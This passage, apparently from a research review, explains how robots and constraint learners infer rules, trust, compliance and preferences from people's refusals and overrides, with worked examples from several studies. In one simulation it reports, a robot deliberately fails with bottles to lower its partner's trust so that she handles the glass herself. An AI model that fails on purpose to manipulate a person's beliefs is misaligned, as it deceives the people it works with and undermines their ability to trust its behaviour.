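| Monday, upstairs | No | A true rule concerns the day, the room or both |
| Monday | Yes | Mondays are allowed |
| Upstairs | Yes | The upstairs room is allowed |
| Tuesday, upstairs | Yes | "Upstairs only on Fridays" is false, so "never upstairs on a Monday" is true |
| Tuesday, upstairs, morning, Ana | Yes | The three rules about mornings are false |

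The user accepted "Monday" and "upstairs" separately, so only the combination can be forbidden. Two of the program's candidate constraints forbade that combination, so it still had to ask about Tuesday. The last proposal eliminated three candidates. QuAcq learns fastest when a "yes" eliminates many candidates, so Bessiere and colleagues had it look for proposals that violate as many of them as possible.

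The storeroom robot's offers of a hoist and a light box followed the same strategy, but they could only make some explanations less likely. QuAcq can delete a candidate after one answer because it assumes that only the constraints determine whether users accept or refuse.

Locating the variables takes few questions because QuAcq repeatedly divides them in half. If a constraint involves *s* of the *n* variables, QuAcq needs at most about 2 × *s* × log₂ *n* questions to find them. For a rule about two squares in a Sudoku, which has 81, that is about 25 questions. For two variables out of 1,000 it is about 40. The number of questions needed to learn all the constraints grows in proportion to

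number of constraints × (log *n* + number of relations)

and QuAcq may need as many further questions as there are candidates to confirm that it has missed nothing.

Bessiere and colleagues tested QuAcq on puzzles and artificial problems whose rules they already knew, rather than on people with timetables to arrange. It needed 196 questions to find 12 constraints among 7,350 candidates, and 8,645 questions to learn the 810 constraints of Sudoku. Sudoku had only 6,480 candidates, so testing each one separately would have taken fewer questions. They accept that problems with so many constraints could require too many questions for a human user. Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Constraints through Partial Queries*, report that a later version, QuAcq2, needs significantly fewer questions.

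A program can be useful before it has learned every rule. When Bessiere and colleagues had QuAcq solve five Sudoku puzzles in a row, it needed 3,859 questions for the first, 1,521 for the second and 34 for the fifth, because it kept the rules it had learned. Someone planning several timetables with the same program could expect a similar drop in questions, though planning the first would be tedious.

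### One wrong "no"

*Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) assumes, like the rest of the literature, that users answer every question correctly. Tsouros and colleagues had pointed out in *Omissions in Constraint Acquisition* (2020) that researchers had not dealt with uncertainty or errors in the answers. The training session shows how much damage a single wrong answer can do.

In the first case, there are no rules, but the user rejects the opening proposal because she misreads "Monday" as "Sunday". She answers correctly from then on, accepting "Monday, upstairs" and five other partial proposals. By then the program has eliminated all seven candidates, leaving her "no" unexplained. Constraint researchers call this a collapse. It normally means that the true constraint is missing from the list, which is the logical version of misspecification. The collapse at least shows that something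 has gone wrong, whereas Bayes' rule gives no warning in that situation.

A tactful "no" is worse. Suppose the user doesn't want to work with Ana but would rather not say so. She blames the room, rejecting "Monday, upstairs" but accepting "Monday" and "upstairs" separately. These are the same answers as in the table, so the program learns never to use the upstairs room on a Monday. It won't correct this mistake, because every later complete proposal has to satisfy the rules it has learned, so it never offers that combination again. If its next proposal also includes Ana, the user needs another excuse and the program learns another false rule.

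A wrong "yes" deletes a true rule. The program may then propose something that rule forbids. When the user refuses, the program either fails because no remaining rule explains the refusal, or attributes it to another rule that happens to fit.

Meeting agents have the same weakness. If B rejected 2 p.m. in New York only because its owner likes to keep that hour free, A will deduce a meeting that doesn't exist and wrongly rule out Philadelphia from noon to 4 p.m. This could realistically happen in Franzin and colleagues' system, which gives agents preferences as well as calendars. When a user sets a minimum preference, the agent rejects any slot below it, so it may refuse a slot because the user is busy or because the user dislikes that slot. Franzin and colleagues left the study of lying agents to future work.

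### Learners that tolerate mistakes

*Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data and Positive and Negative Example Solutions* (2026) notes that research on learning constraints from unreliable answers is recent and that nobody has yet clearly defined a realistic use case for it. Timetabling for people who would rather not give their reasons might be one.

One approach is to require more evidence before accepting or deleting a rule. *Robust constraint acquisition by sequential analysis* (Prestwich, 2020) uses a statistical test that keeps collecting data until there is enough to decide. The method learns from examples already labelled as solutions or non-solutions, so, unlike QuAcq, it doesn't choose its own questions.

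Another approach limits the effect of each wrong answer. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026) presents FastCA, which picks one candidate constraint at a time and asks whether a partial assignment that violates it is acceptable. If the answer is yes, FastCA deletes the candidate. If the answer is no, it checks which constraint on those variables is responsible. A wrong "yes" can remove a true constraint and a wrong "no" can leave an unnecessary one, but FastCA continues with the remaining candidates. The paper contrasts this with QuAcq and its relatives, in which one wrong answer can invalidate the whole search.

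But FastCA doesn't detect or correct the error. If a tactful user blames the upstairs room, FastCA will learn the same false rule as QuAcq. It can also ask as many questions as there are candidates, up to 19,440 for the version of Sudoku that Belmecheri and colleagues used and 57,120 for a job-scheduling problem. They therefore replaced the human user with a neural network trained on labelled examples, which answers quickly but sometimes makes mistakes.

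Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, address false rules learned from too few examples. If every past training session took place in the morning, a program might conclude that sessions must be in the morning. Their method estimates the probability that each learned constraint is correct and questions the user to find and repair the doubtful ones. QuAcq doesn't revisit learned rules, so a similar check might catch a careless "no", though it would catch a tactful one only if the user answered differently the second time.

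Users could also explain their refusals. In the 1990s, Freuder and Wallace proposed a system in which the user responds to a bad suggestion by naming a constraint it violates, but this is hard for people who don't think in constraints. Mechqrane and Bessiere (2026), in *Active Constraint Acquisition Using Large Language Models*, let users explain in ordinary sentences instead. Their program, LlmAcq, prompts the user for a reason with every "no", and a language model translates the reason into one or more constraints. The user must confirm each constraint before LlmAcq adds it. If the explanation yields nothing usable, the program uses partial questions instead.

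On logic puzzles, LlmAcq needed far fewer questions than QuAcq2. Mechqrane and Bessiere also collected written explanations from 12 people and used them to design a more realistic simulation. They found that the program could learn several constraints from a single answer, because people often explain a refusal with a general rule. A user who says "the upstairs room is never free on Mondays" answers four of the questions in the table.

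The confirmation step protects users from a language model that misunderstands them, although Mechqrane and Bessiere allow users to skip it. The step does not protect against a false reason, because someone who has blamed the room to avoid talking about Ana will presumably confirm the rule about the room.

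## Robots that estimate trust, ability and compliance from human overrides

A constraint learner interprets every refusal as a sign that the proposal broke a rule. Robots that work alongside people need to account for other explanations, because people often stop a robot from doing something that it can do and is allowed to do. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot arm cleared a table together. The robot could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving a wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break.

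Some models of people who overrule robots estimate the possible causes separately, such as what the person wants, what she can do and what she thinks of the robot. Others estimate a single probability that she will comply next time, whatever her reasons. Separate estimates are more useful for deciding how to respond, but the robot needs more evidence to learn them.

### Trust and the wine glass

In Chen and colleagues' task, a table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or intervenes and moves the object herself. The team scores nothing if she intervenes. If she doesn't, the team gains points when the robot succeeds and may lose points when the robot fails.

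Chen and colleagues assume that people make this decision by noisily rational choice. If b is the person's estimate of the probability that the robot will succeed, then

P(lets the robot continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure]))

The table shows the points for each object and what the formula predicts for two invented people, a doubtful one who expects the robot to succeed half the time and a confident one who expects it to succeed nine times in ten.

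| Object | Points for success | Points for failure | Doubtful person intervenes | Confident person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 38% | 29% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 73% | 20% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 95% | 14% |

The doubtful person is nearly seven times as likely as the confident one to intervene on the wine glass, so an intervention there is good evidence of distrust. She is only 1.3 times as likely to intervene on a sealed bottle, because it would matter little if the robot dropped it.

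In the full model, trust is a hidden number from 1 to 7, and b depends on both trust and the object. To find out how trust changes, Chen and colleagues had 222 people online watch videos of the robot, choose whether to intervene, and rate their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell furthest among people who had trusted the robot most. After an intervention, trust stayed the same or dropped slightly, presumably because people who intervene never see whether the robot would have succeeded.

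Including trust only modestly improved the model's predictions of when people would intervene. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit (higher is better), was −153.4 with trust and −156.4 without it. The model with trust had two adjustable parameters per object instead of one.

The robot treats trust as a hidden variable in a POMDP. It plans to start with the bottles, where people are least likely to interfere, and to leave the glass until they have seen it succeed a few times. A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass because it is worth the most.

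Chen and colleagues compared these two robots in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20 people and a real robot. The robots always succeeded unless someone intervened. In both experiments, teams scored significantly higher with the robot that modelled trust. Online, its partners intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the laboratory, they never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass.

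It is unclear how much of this improvement came from inferring each person's trust, because Chen and colleagues did not test a robot that simply took the safest objects first. Such a robot might have done just as well without learning anything from interventions. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones. People who let the other robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust, which made up for the larger number who intervened.

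Estimating trust matters more when the robot is unreliable. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to find out how much its partner trusted it. If she intervened, it went on to the glass, expecting her to intervene again. If she let it take the can, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would trust it less and take the glass herself. This strategy scored −1.36 on average over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. However, Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, which might stop being true if it often dropped bottles on purpose.

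*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a later model that also links takeovers to trust. In this model, trust depends on the type of incident the robot met, whether the robot handled it and whether the person took over.

Both models would misinterpret someone who wants to carry the wine glass herself because it belonged to her grandmother. The robot would infer that she doesn't trust it and start moving bottles to reassure her, which would not change her mind. This was unlikely in the experiments because Chen and colleagues told participants how many points each outcome was worth. Other researchers have used preferences to explain overrides. For example, *AAMAS'22 paper* (Oliehoek, 2022) describes a machine that adapts to the unknown preferences of a person who can override it.

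### A shopping list and three unknowns

Lee and colleagues developed a model called TICC-POMDP, short for trust, intent and capability calibration, which estimates several causes at once. They tested it in a shopping task in which a person and a robot take turns picking up items from a table. Only the person knows the shopping list, and she cannot tell the robot what is on it. The robot keeps a belief about three hidden variables:

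- the person's intent, meaning which shopping list she has
- her capability for picking up each kind of item
- what she believes about the robot's capability

The third variable serves the same purpose as trust in Chen and colleagues' model. TICC-POMDP has no separate variable for trust. Lee and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire.

A robot has to estimate a person's intent and capability together because the same behaviour can reflect either. Suppose the robot considers two shopping lists equally likely, and only one includes a bottle of cleaning fluid. It assumes that a person who needs the fluid and can pick it up will reach for it on half of her turns. If she goes three turns without reaching for it, the probability that it is on her list falls from 0.50 to 0.11. But if she can't pick it up and knows she can't, she wouldn't reach for it whichever list she had, so the probability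 should stay at 0.50. A robot that wrongly assumes she can pick it up will leave it out of the shopping.

To learn about capability, TICC-POMDP separates what someone tries to do from whether it works:

P(next state | action) = Σ P(next state | outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The sum runs over two outcomes, success and failure. The first factor describes the world, which Lee and colleagues assume both partners already understand. The second is the person's capability. The robot estimates this by dividing her successes by her attempts, after adding a few imaginary attempts at the start to represent its initial belief. The robot assumes she keeps a similar count for it. The counts carry over between shopping trips, even though the list changes each time.

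A plain refusal still adds nothing to either count. Lee and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting the person indicate that she wants an item but can't pick it up. The robot records this as a failed attempt and as evidence that the item is on her list. It therefore learns that the obstacle is ability, which the storeroom robot could not learn from the worker's "no".

The robot can communicate its own limits by hovering over an item that it can't pick up. To encourage this, Lee and colleagues give it a small extra reward for making the person's beliefs about it more accurate. Accuracy is measured by the overlap between the robot's actual chances of success and failure and the chances the person expects. For example, if the robot succeeds with an item 80% of the time but the person expects 50%, the overlap is 0.5 for success plus 0.2 for failure, or 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement.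 Without this reward, the robot would have less reason to use a turn to demonstrate a weakness, because most of the benefit comes in later rounds.

Lee and colleagues tested the model with 28 people and a real Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm. Participants could not pick up the cleaning fluid, and the robot could not pick up the sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, but their marks were visible only under ultraviolet light, so participants had a 50% chance of choosing a good one, compared with 80% for the robot. Each partner had six turns to help collect a shopping list of eight or nine items, too many for the person to collect alone. Fourteen participants worked with the TICC-POMDP robot for five rounds. The other 14 worked with a robot that inferred the shopping list but had no model of either partner's capability.

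Lee and colleagues excluded four people who failed a consistency check and found that teams with the TICC-POMDP robot scored significantly more over the last three rounds (p = 0.002). These teams scored more in each of the three rounds, but only the fourth-round difference was significant by itself. The robot's estimates of what participants could do became more accurate over the rounds, and so did participants' beliefs about the robot.

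Participants also reported more trust in the TICC-POMDP robot at the end (p = 0.037), but this was one of four survey questions, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought the robot understood what they could do, inferred their intentions or trusted them.

This is good evidence that a robot can help a team by tracking both partners' abilities, though the comparison does not show whether the gain came from the capability estimates or from the reward for teaching. The experiment also did not test overrides, because participants could not stop the robot from doing anything. They could only pick up an item, do nothing or indicate that they were unable to pick one up. Their inabilities were rules of the game, so they had no reason to be embarrassed about admitting them, whereas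 someone with a bad back might be.

### Will she switch to the robot's plan?

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes the human partner with a single number, adaptability, which is the probability that the person will switch to the robot's plan. In an online simulation, a robot and a person carried a table through a door. The robot preferred to face the door, which gave its sensor a clear view, but the participants had chosen the opposite arrangement. When the two tried to turn the table in different directions, it did not move, and the robot used these disagreements to estimate the person's adaptability. It began by insisting on its own plan and gave way if the person seemed unlikely to switch. In an experiment with 69 people, 57% of those who worked with this robot switched to the better plan, compared with 26% of those whose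 robot had learned their preference by exchanging roles with them. Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave way (p = 0.048). In a follow-up experiment, people who had got their own way trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched when they repeated the task. In another experiment, people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Some refused to step aside because they expected it to give way again, which is the kind of strategic behaviour that Çelikok and colleagues warned about.

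In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to a person who steers the robot. The robot again gave way to stubborn partners to keep their trust.

### Steering across a frozen lake

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar approach to a computer game in which a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. The lake is an 8 × 8 grid with holes and slippery squares. If the robot steps on a slippery square, it falls into a hole and has to start again.

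The person chooses every move, but the robot can interrupt by not carrying it out, or take control by making a different one. The person then accepts or opposes the intervention. Both partners make mistakes about which neighbouring squares are slippery. The person is right 90% of the time in clear view and 40% of the time in fog, while the robot is right 75% of the time in both. The person also has a perfectly accurate sensor that she can pay to use. The team's score is

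80 − steps − 10 × falls − 2 × sensor uses + 30 if the robot reaches the goal

A team that reaches the goal in 20 steps after one fall and two uses of the sensor therefore scores 76.

The robot uses an algorithm called Bayes-POMCP to decide when to intervene. The algorithm combines an estimate of the person's compliance with a search through possible continuations of the game. Let μ be the probability that she accepts an intervention. The robot starts with the distribution Beta(1,1), which makes every value of μ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she accepts one intervention and then refuses three, the probability of those responses in that order is μ(1 − μ)³. Multiplying the starting distribution by this expression and rescaling gives Beta(2,4). Each acceptance adds 1 to the first number, and each refusal adds 1 to the second. The mean of the distribution is the first number divided by the sum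 of the two.

| Response | Belief about μ | Predicted chance that she accepts next time |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Beta(1,1) | 1/2 |
| Accepts | Beta(2,1) | 2/3 |
| Refuses | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 |
| Refuses | Beta(2,3) | 2/5 |
| Refuses | Beta(2,4) | 1/3 |

TICC-POMDP uses the same arithmetic for ability, with successes in place of acceptances. The calculation is quick enough to run during a game, but four responses leave μ quite uncertain. Under Beta(2,4), there is a 90% chance that μ lies between about 0.08 and 0.66.

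### From the estimate to an intervention

When the person chooses a move, Bayes-POMCP simulates 100 continuations of the game. In each one, it draws a value of μ from its belief and has the robot carry out the move, interrupt it or take control, with or without an explanation. The simulated person then accepts with probability μ. If she opposes the robot, she either uses the sensor or makes her own move. The algorithm updates the belief in the simulation after each response and continues until later points would hardly matter.

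The algorithm runs more simulations of options that have scored well so far or that it has rarely tried. The robot then chooses the option with the highest average score. The calculation takes less than a second per move.

A simplified example shows how μ affects the decision. Suppose the robot thinks that the person's next step has a 30% chance of ending in a fall. The fall would cost 18 points, 10 for the fall itself and 8 for the steps needed to get back, so letting her go ahead costs 5.4 points on average. Interrupting costs 1 point for the lost turn. If she then accepts, a detour costs 2 more, and if she refuses, she takes the risky step anyway. The expected cost of interrupting is

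1 + 2μ + 5.4 × (1 − μ)

When μ is 1/3, this cost is 5.27 and the robot interrupts. One more refusal lowers μ to 2/7 and raises the cost to 5.43, so the robot lets her go ahead. The actual search looks further ahead, so it can also account for how her response to an early interruption would improve later decisions.

### The two studies

In the first study, Natarajan and colleagues gave 30 people a robot that followed a fixed rule instead of Bayes-POMCP, to learn how people respond to different styles of intervention. The robot intervened when the next move looked slippery, led into a hole or took it much further from the goal, and it gave way if the person insisted. Each person played two rounds under each of five conditions: no help, interruption, interruption with an explanation, taking control, and taking control with an explanation.

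The analysis excluded one participant who failed every round, leaving 29. Teams scored significantly more with any of the four kinds of intervention than with no help (p ≤ 0.001), and they did best when the robot took control. Explanations made no significant difference to the score. But most participants preferred interruption with an explanation, and most ranked taking control last. A robot that tried only to maximise the score would therefore choose the style that most participants liked least.

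In the second study, 28 new participants played two rounds with each of three robots. One used Bayes-POMCP, one used the fixed rule from the first study, and one used an adversarial version of Bayes-POMCP that tried to make the team's score as low as possible. Natarajan and colleagues left out two participants who had problems with the display and one who failed all six rounds. For the other 25, they report these results:

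| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Team score | Bayes-POMCP highest, then the fixed rule, then the adversarial robot, whose scores were negative (p < 0.001 for each difference) |
| Trust, on a five-point scale | Bayes-POMCP above the fixed rule (z = 4.19, p < 0.001), and the fixed rule above the adversarial robot (z = 7.93, p < 0.001) |
| Willingness to comply | The same order as for trust, with significant differences |
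| Likeability | Bayes-POMCP and the fixed rule about equal, both above the adversarial robot |
| Favourite robot | Bayes-POMCP for 17 people, the fixed rule for 5, and no answer from 3 |

Natarajan and colleagues summarise their results as favouring Bayes-POMCP on all ratings, but in their supplementary analysis they found no significant difference in likeability between it and the fixed rule. Everyone who answered the preference question ranked the adversarial robot last.

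The comparison with the fixed rule is more useful. Unlike the fixed rule, Bayes-POMCP estimated compliance, looked further ahead and could change its style of intervention, so the second study shows that the combination worked better but not how much the estimate of compliance contributed.

Natarajan and colleagues tested in simulation how much the model of the person contributes, by replacing it with the assumption that the person responds at random. On 8 × 8 maps, Bayes-POMCP scored about 80 on average with 100 simulations per move. The version without a model of the person scored about 18, or 35 with five times as many simulations. However, the simulated people behaved much like the model of a person in Bayes-POMCP. They had their own rates of compliance and headed for the goal, apart from occasional random moves. Some became more or less compliant during the game, and Bayes-POMCP also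 did best with them.

The second study also made refusing harder. Participants could use the sensor at most five times, because Natarajan and colleagues wanted them to rely on the robot. The algorithm counts using the sensor after an intervention as opposition, so the cap limited one of the two ways people could refuse. The earlier *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality* (Natarajan, Xue and Gombolay, 2023) also put opposing and verifying the robot's choice in the same category. If a careful person checks the robot's warning, finds that it was right and then follows it, her check lowers the estimate of her compliance as much as ignoring the warning would.

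### When the reason matters

From the estimate μ = 1/3, the robot can predict that the person will probably refuse the next intervention, but the estimate does not help it decide whether to explain itself, offer help or suggest something else. In the storeroom, a worker who has accepted one box and refused three would have the same estimate whether she refused because of weight, other work or distrust, although each reason calls for a different response. A robot that estimated only her compliance would probably stop asking.

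Similarly, suppose the person on the lake accepted once in fog and refused three times in clear view. Her choices would be sensible, because she sees better than the robot in clear view and worse in fog. If the robot kept a separate count for each condition, it would predict that she accepts 2/3 of the time in fog and 1/5 of the time in clear view. With a single count, it would predict 1/3 in both, so it would intervene too rarely in fog, where she needs its help, and too often in clear view.

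Her refusals are also evidence about the ice. Suppose that a square is equally likely to be safe or slippery, that she and the robot make mistakes independently, and that each mistakes safe squares for slippery ones as often as the reverse. If the robot judges a square slippery and she insists that it is safe, the probability that it is slippery is 25% in clear view and 82% in fog. In clear view, then, the robot should usually believe her. But Bayes-POMCP updates only its belief about her compliance, so it becomes less likely to interrupt her while remaining just as convinced that the square is slippery. It may then correctly decide not to interrupt her, but only because it expects her to refuse, and it would make the same mistake about the square with the next person.

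The main argument for using a single number is that the robot can learn it from few interactions, and participants played only two rounds with each robot. After four responses, the robot's estimate of even one probability is still very uncertain. Bayes-POMCP simplifies a more general method that also learns how the hidden state changes and how people respond in each state. With 64 positions, five robot actions and two possible responses, a full version of that method would have to estimate more than 20,000 probabilities, even before adding any hidden states for the person.

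Knowing why a person refuses is also useful only if it can change what the robot does. On the lake, the robot can interrupt, take control or explain, and the first study found that explanations did not raise the score. The probability of acceptance may be most of what the robot needs to choose when to interrupt. The storeroom robot has more options, so it has more to gain from finding out why the worker refuses.

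The argument is weaker over longer periods. With plain counting, someone who has refused 20 interventions and accepted none has an estimated compliance of 1/22, and would have to accept the next 20 to bring it back to 1/2. Chen and colleagues' model can respond faster because it includes a rule for how trust changes after each success or failure. A robot that works with the same person for months will also have enough data for separate estimates if it sometimes varies what it offers.

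The robot could also keep using the single number to decide when to intervene, and then ask the player for a reason when she refuses unexpectedly. In the lake game, the robot can explain itself to the player, but she can reply only by moving or using the sensor. Natarajan's *Adaptive Agents for Mixed-Initiative Human-AI Collaborations* proposes two-way communication as the next step. A player could then tell the robot that she can see the square clearly and that it is safe.

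## A shared clean-up task: learning which jobs a person wants to do

In *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023), the robot estimates how much each job is worth to the person. From her compliance rate alone, it couldn't work out which jobs to leave to her. In one of the paper's examples, a person unloading a dishwasher with a robot doesn't trust it with glass or china, so she wants to unload those herself and leave the cutlery to the robot. The robot is safest with plates, because they stand upright. To divide the work well, it has to learn her wishes from what she picks up.

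Zhao and colleagues describe this as a game in which the team's reward on each turn is a sum:

team reward = task reward + robot's personal reward + person's personal reward

Each partner's personal reward depends on that partner's own actions. Both partners try to maximise the total of the task reward and the two personal rewards. The person knows all three, but the robot knows only the task reward and its own, so it has to infer hers. They choose their actions at the same time, then each sees what the other did.

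Zhao and colleagues describe the personal rewards as constraints, but they are soft constraints, and a low reward can have several causes. The robot's reward for picking up a glass is low because its two-fingered gripper might drop the glass. The person's reward for unloading glasses is high because she distrusts the robot. The robot learns only how much she values a job, which may be enough to divide up the work but wouldn't be enough to decide whether to fetch a hoist.

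In the experiments, the partners clear a workspace containing three types of object: heavy and fragile, heavy and sturdy, and light and fragile. On each turn, each partner chooses a type to clear or waits. A heavy object moves only if both choose it on the same turn. The team earns 2 points per object and loses 1 point per turn. A round ends when all the objects are cleared, so the person can put off a heavy object but can't avoid it. The game therefore can't represent someone who is unable to lift heavy objects, since her round would never end.

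### One refused crate

Reaching for a heavy object is pointless unless the robot joins in, so the person's choice depends on what she expects it to do. Zhao and colleagues' robot assumes that she is optimistic and judges each action as if the robot will respond in the best possible way. Let θ be one possible set of personal rewards. The best-case reward of an action is the highest team reward that any robot action could produce alongside it if θ were true. The robot then applies noisily rational choice:

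P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × best-case reward of the action under θ)

Suppose that a heavy crate and a light glass remain, and that the robot's personal reward is 3 for moving the crate and 0 for anything else. It considers two equally likely possibilities, with invented figures:

| The person's personal rewards | Best case if she reaches for the crate | Best case if she takes the glass |
|---|---|---|
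| Happy to lift: crate 8, glass 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Prefers light work: crate 2, glass 8 | 6 | 9 |

For example, the 12 is 2 for clearing the crate, minus 1 for the turn, plus 3 for the robot and 8 for the person.

The robot reaches for the crate, but the person takes the glass. If β is 1, someone who is happy to lift would take the glass about once in 8,000 turns, so a single refusal would make the robot almost certain that the person prefers light work.

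The version that Zhao and colleagues ran is more cautious. For each possibility, it replaces the best-case reward with 0.9 if her action was the best one available and 0.1 if it wasn't. The refusal then multiplies the odds that she prefers light work by exp(0.9 − 0.1), or about 2.2. This raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.69, and two more refusals in the same situation would raise it to 0.92.

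This change is meant to stop the robot from favouring one possibility over another when both predict the same choice. It also keeps one careless choice from determining what the robot concludes. The drawback is that the robot ignores how much the person gave up. Turning down a crate worth 9 points more than the glass counts the same as turning down one worth 1 point more, although refusals at high stakes are usually better evidence of the person's reason.

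### Leaving the person a choice

Zhao and colleagues tested two robots that update their beliefs in this way. The first, the Bayesian Learner (BaL), chooses the action with the highest expected team reward. The second, the Bayesian Information Seeking Learner (BaISL), also tries to put the person in situations where her choice will be informative.

Suppose three bowls and a cup are left in the dishwasher. The cup is worth 10 to the person and 7 to the robot, and a bowl is worth 4 to either of them. The robot doesn't know whether the person prefers cups or bowls. If it takes the cup, she can only take a bowl, which reveals nothing about her preference, and the team loses 3 points. If it takes a bowl first, she can choose, and she takes the cup.

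To encourage such moves, BaISL adds a bonus to the value of each of its actions:

bonus = entropy of the current belief − expected entropy after the person's next choice

The robot calculates the second term by assuming she will make the most informative choice she can. It looks only one turn ahead and drops the bonus once the leading explanations predict the same action.

Sometimes the robot learns most by waiting and watching, which uses up a turn. BaISL therefore did worse than BaL in the first round with perfectly rational simulated partners, and in the first two rounds with noisy ones. In the clean-up task as a whole, it was not significantly better than BaL.

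Seeking information helped more in a second task, in which one partner had to act as bait for an enemy spaceship while the other shot it. In one example, the robot slightly preferred to be the bait and the person strongly preferred it. With BaL, the robot took the role at once, so the person had to shoot, and the robot learned nothing about her preference. With BaISL, the robot waited a turn, saw her move into position as bait, and took the shooting role. Over 20 random configurations with rational simulated partners, BaISL reliably did better than BaL.

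The robot could also ask the person what she prefers. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner called COIL that asks about a preference only if the answer should save more effort than asking takes. In a simulation with 15 objects and moderate teaching costs, COIL asked about 4 such questions per run and had a total cost of 840, compared with 7 questions and a total cost of 974 for a robot that chose questions by information gain. COIL saved effort by letting the person handle objects that appeared only once, so it didn't need to learn her preferences for them. However, it has to be given the tasks in advance, and it assumes that preferences never change.

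### Partners who fit the assumption and partners who don't

Zhao and colleagues ran the clean-up task for six rounds with each of 100 random configurations of personal rewards. The robot was given the person's reward values, but not which value belonged to which job, so the true explanation was always among those it considered.

They compared BaL and BaISL with two other robots. One used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt), which learned a single combined reward instead of separating the three parts. The other, which they call Prag-Ped, assumed that the person was trying to teach it. They paired each robot with three kinds of simulated people:

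- an optimistic person, who expects the best possible response from the robot, as BaL and BaISL assume
- an uncertain person, who treats all of the robot's actions as equally likely
- a pedagogic person, who considers how her actions will change the robot's belief, as Prag-Ped assumes

With rational versions of the optimistic and uncertain people, BaL and BaISL achieved the best possible reward after the first round. They also did well with noisy versions. With the pedagogic person, Prag-Ped did best whether or not she was noisy.

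The uncertain person is a useful test because none of the robots had the right model of her. In the crate example, suppose she is happy to lift but thinks the robot is equally likely to choose any of its four actions. Reaching for the crate earns the team 12 points if the robot joins her, 1 if it takes the glass, and −1 if it does anything else, an average of 2.75. Taking the glass earns 3 points whatever the robot does, so she takes it. BaL would wrongly infer that she probably prefers light work, when she only doubted that the robot would help. Such mistakes evidently did little lasting damage in the simulations, perhaps because she had many other chances to show what she liked.

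### The pilot study

Zhao and colleagues then had five people clear objects on a screen by controlling a simulated robot arm, with another arm as their partner. Each person played three rounds with each of the four robots. After each set, participants rated how fluently the team worked, whether it improved, how much they liked the robot as a partner, and whether the robot had learned their personal rewards.

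| Robot | Share of the best possible reward in the third round |
|---|---|
| BaISL | 86% |
| BaL | 72% |
| MaxEnt | 62% |
| Prag-Ped | 48% |

Participants also rated BaISL and BaL as more fluent than the other two. Zhao and colleagues did no statistical tests because they had only five participants. One participant scoring 70 percentage points higher would account for the whole difference between BaISL and BaL. Zhao and colleagues needed to know each participant's personal rewards to calculate these percentages, so participants were presumably playing for assigned points rather than choosing the jobs they liked.

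Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may reason more like the optimistic model than the pedagogic one. That is possible, but Prag-Ped was also at a disadvantage because it assumes that the person sees the robot's action before choosing her own, whereas in this task they choose at the same time.

### Refusing in order to teach

BaL and BaISL assume that a person who turns down the crate does so because another job is worth more to her and the team. She might also turn it down because of what the robot will learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies games in which a person and a robot share the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The paper proves that acting as she would alone is not optimal, because she can sometimes do better by teaching the robot.

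Prag-Ped comes from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), which turns this idea into a model of how people choose:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × expected team reward, given the goal, the action and the robot's belief)

The expected reward includes the benefit of leaving the robot better informed. The robot uses the same formula to interpret her actions, so it takes into account that she may be teaching.

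Fisac and colleagues illustrate the effect with a person who wants to make soup and a robot that thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach, and she waits when she has the chance to add it. A robot that takes her actions literally learns little, since someone making salad might have left the spinach to the robot. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make her goal clear.

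Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants salad, and suppose a person making soup always waits. If the literal robot expects a person making salad to wait half the time, seeing her wait raises its probability of soup from 20% to 33%. If the pragmatic robot expects a person making salad to wait only 10% of the time, seeing her wait raises its probability of soup to 71%, and it can start on the soup.

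In simulations with four recipes and β = 5, teams with a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic person cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for teams that did not take teaching into account. At β = 1, the figures were only 29% and 24%, because noisy choices are hard to interpret either way. Fisac and colleagues did not test the model with people. They point out that partners can settle on different conventions. For example, pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the red object" if both partners expected it to, so a robot with the wrong convention could misread even a carefully chosen refusal.

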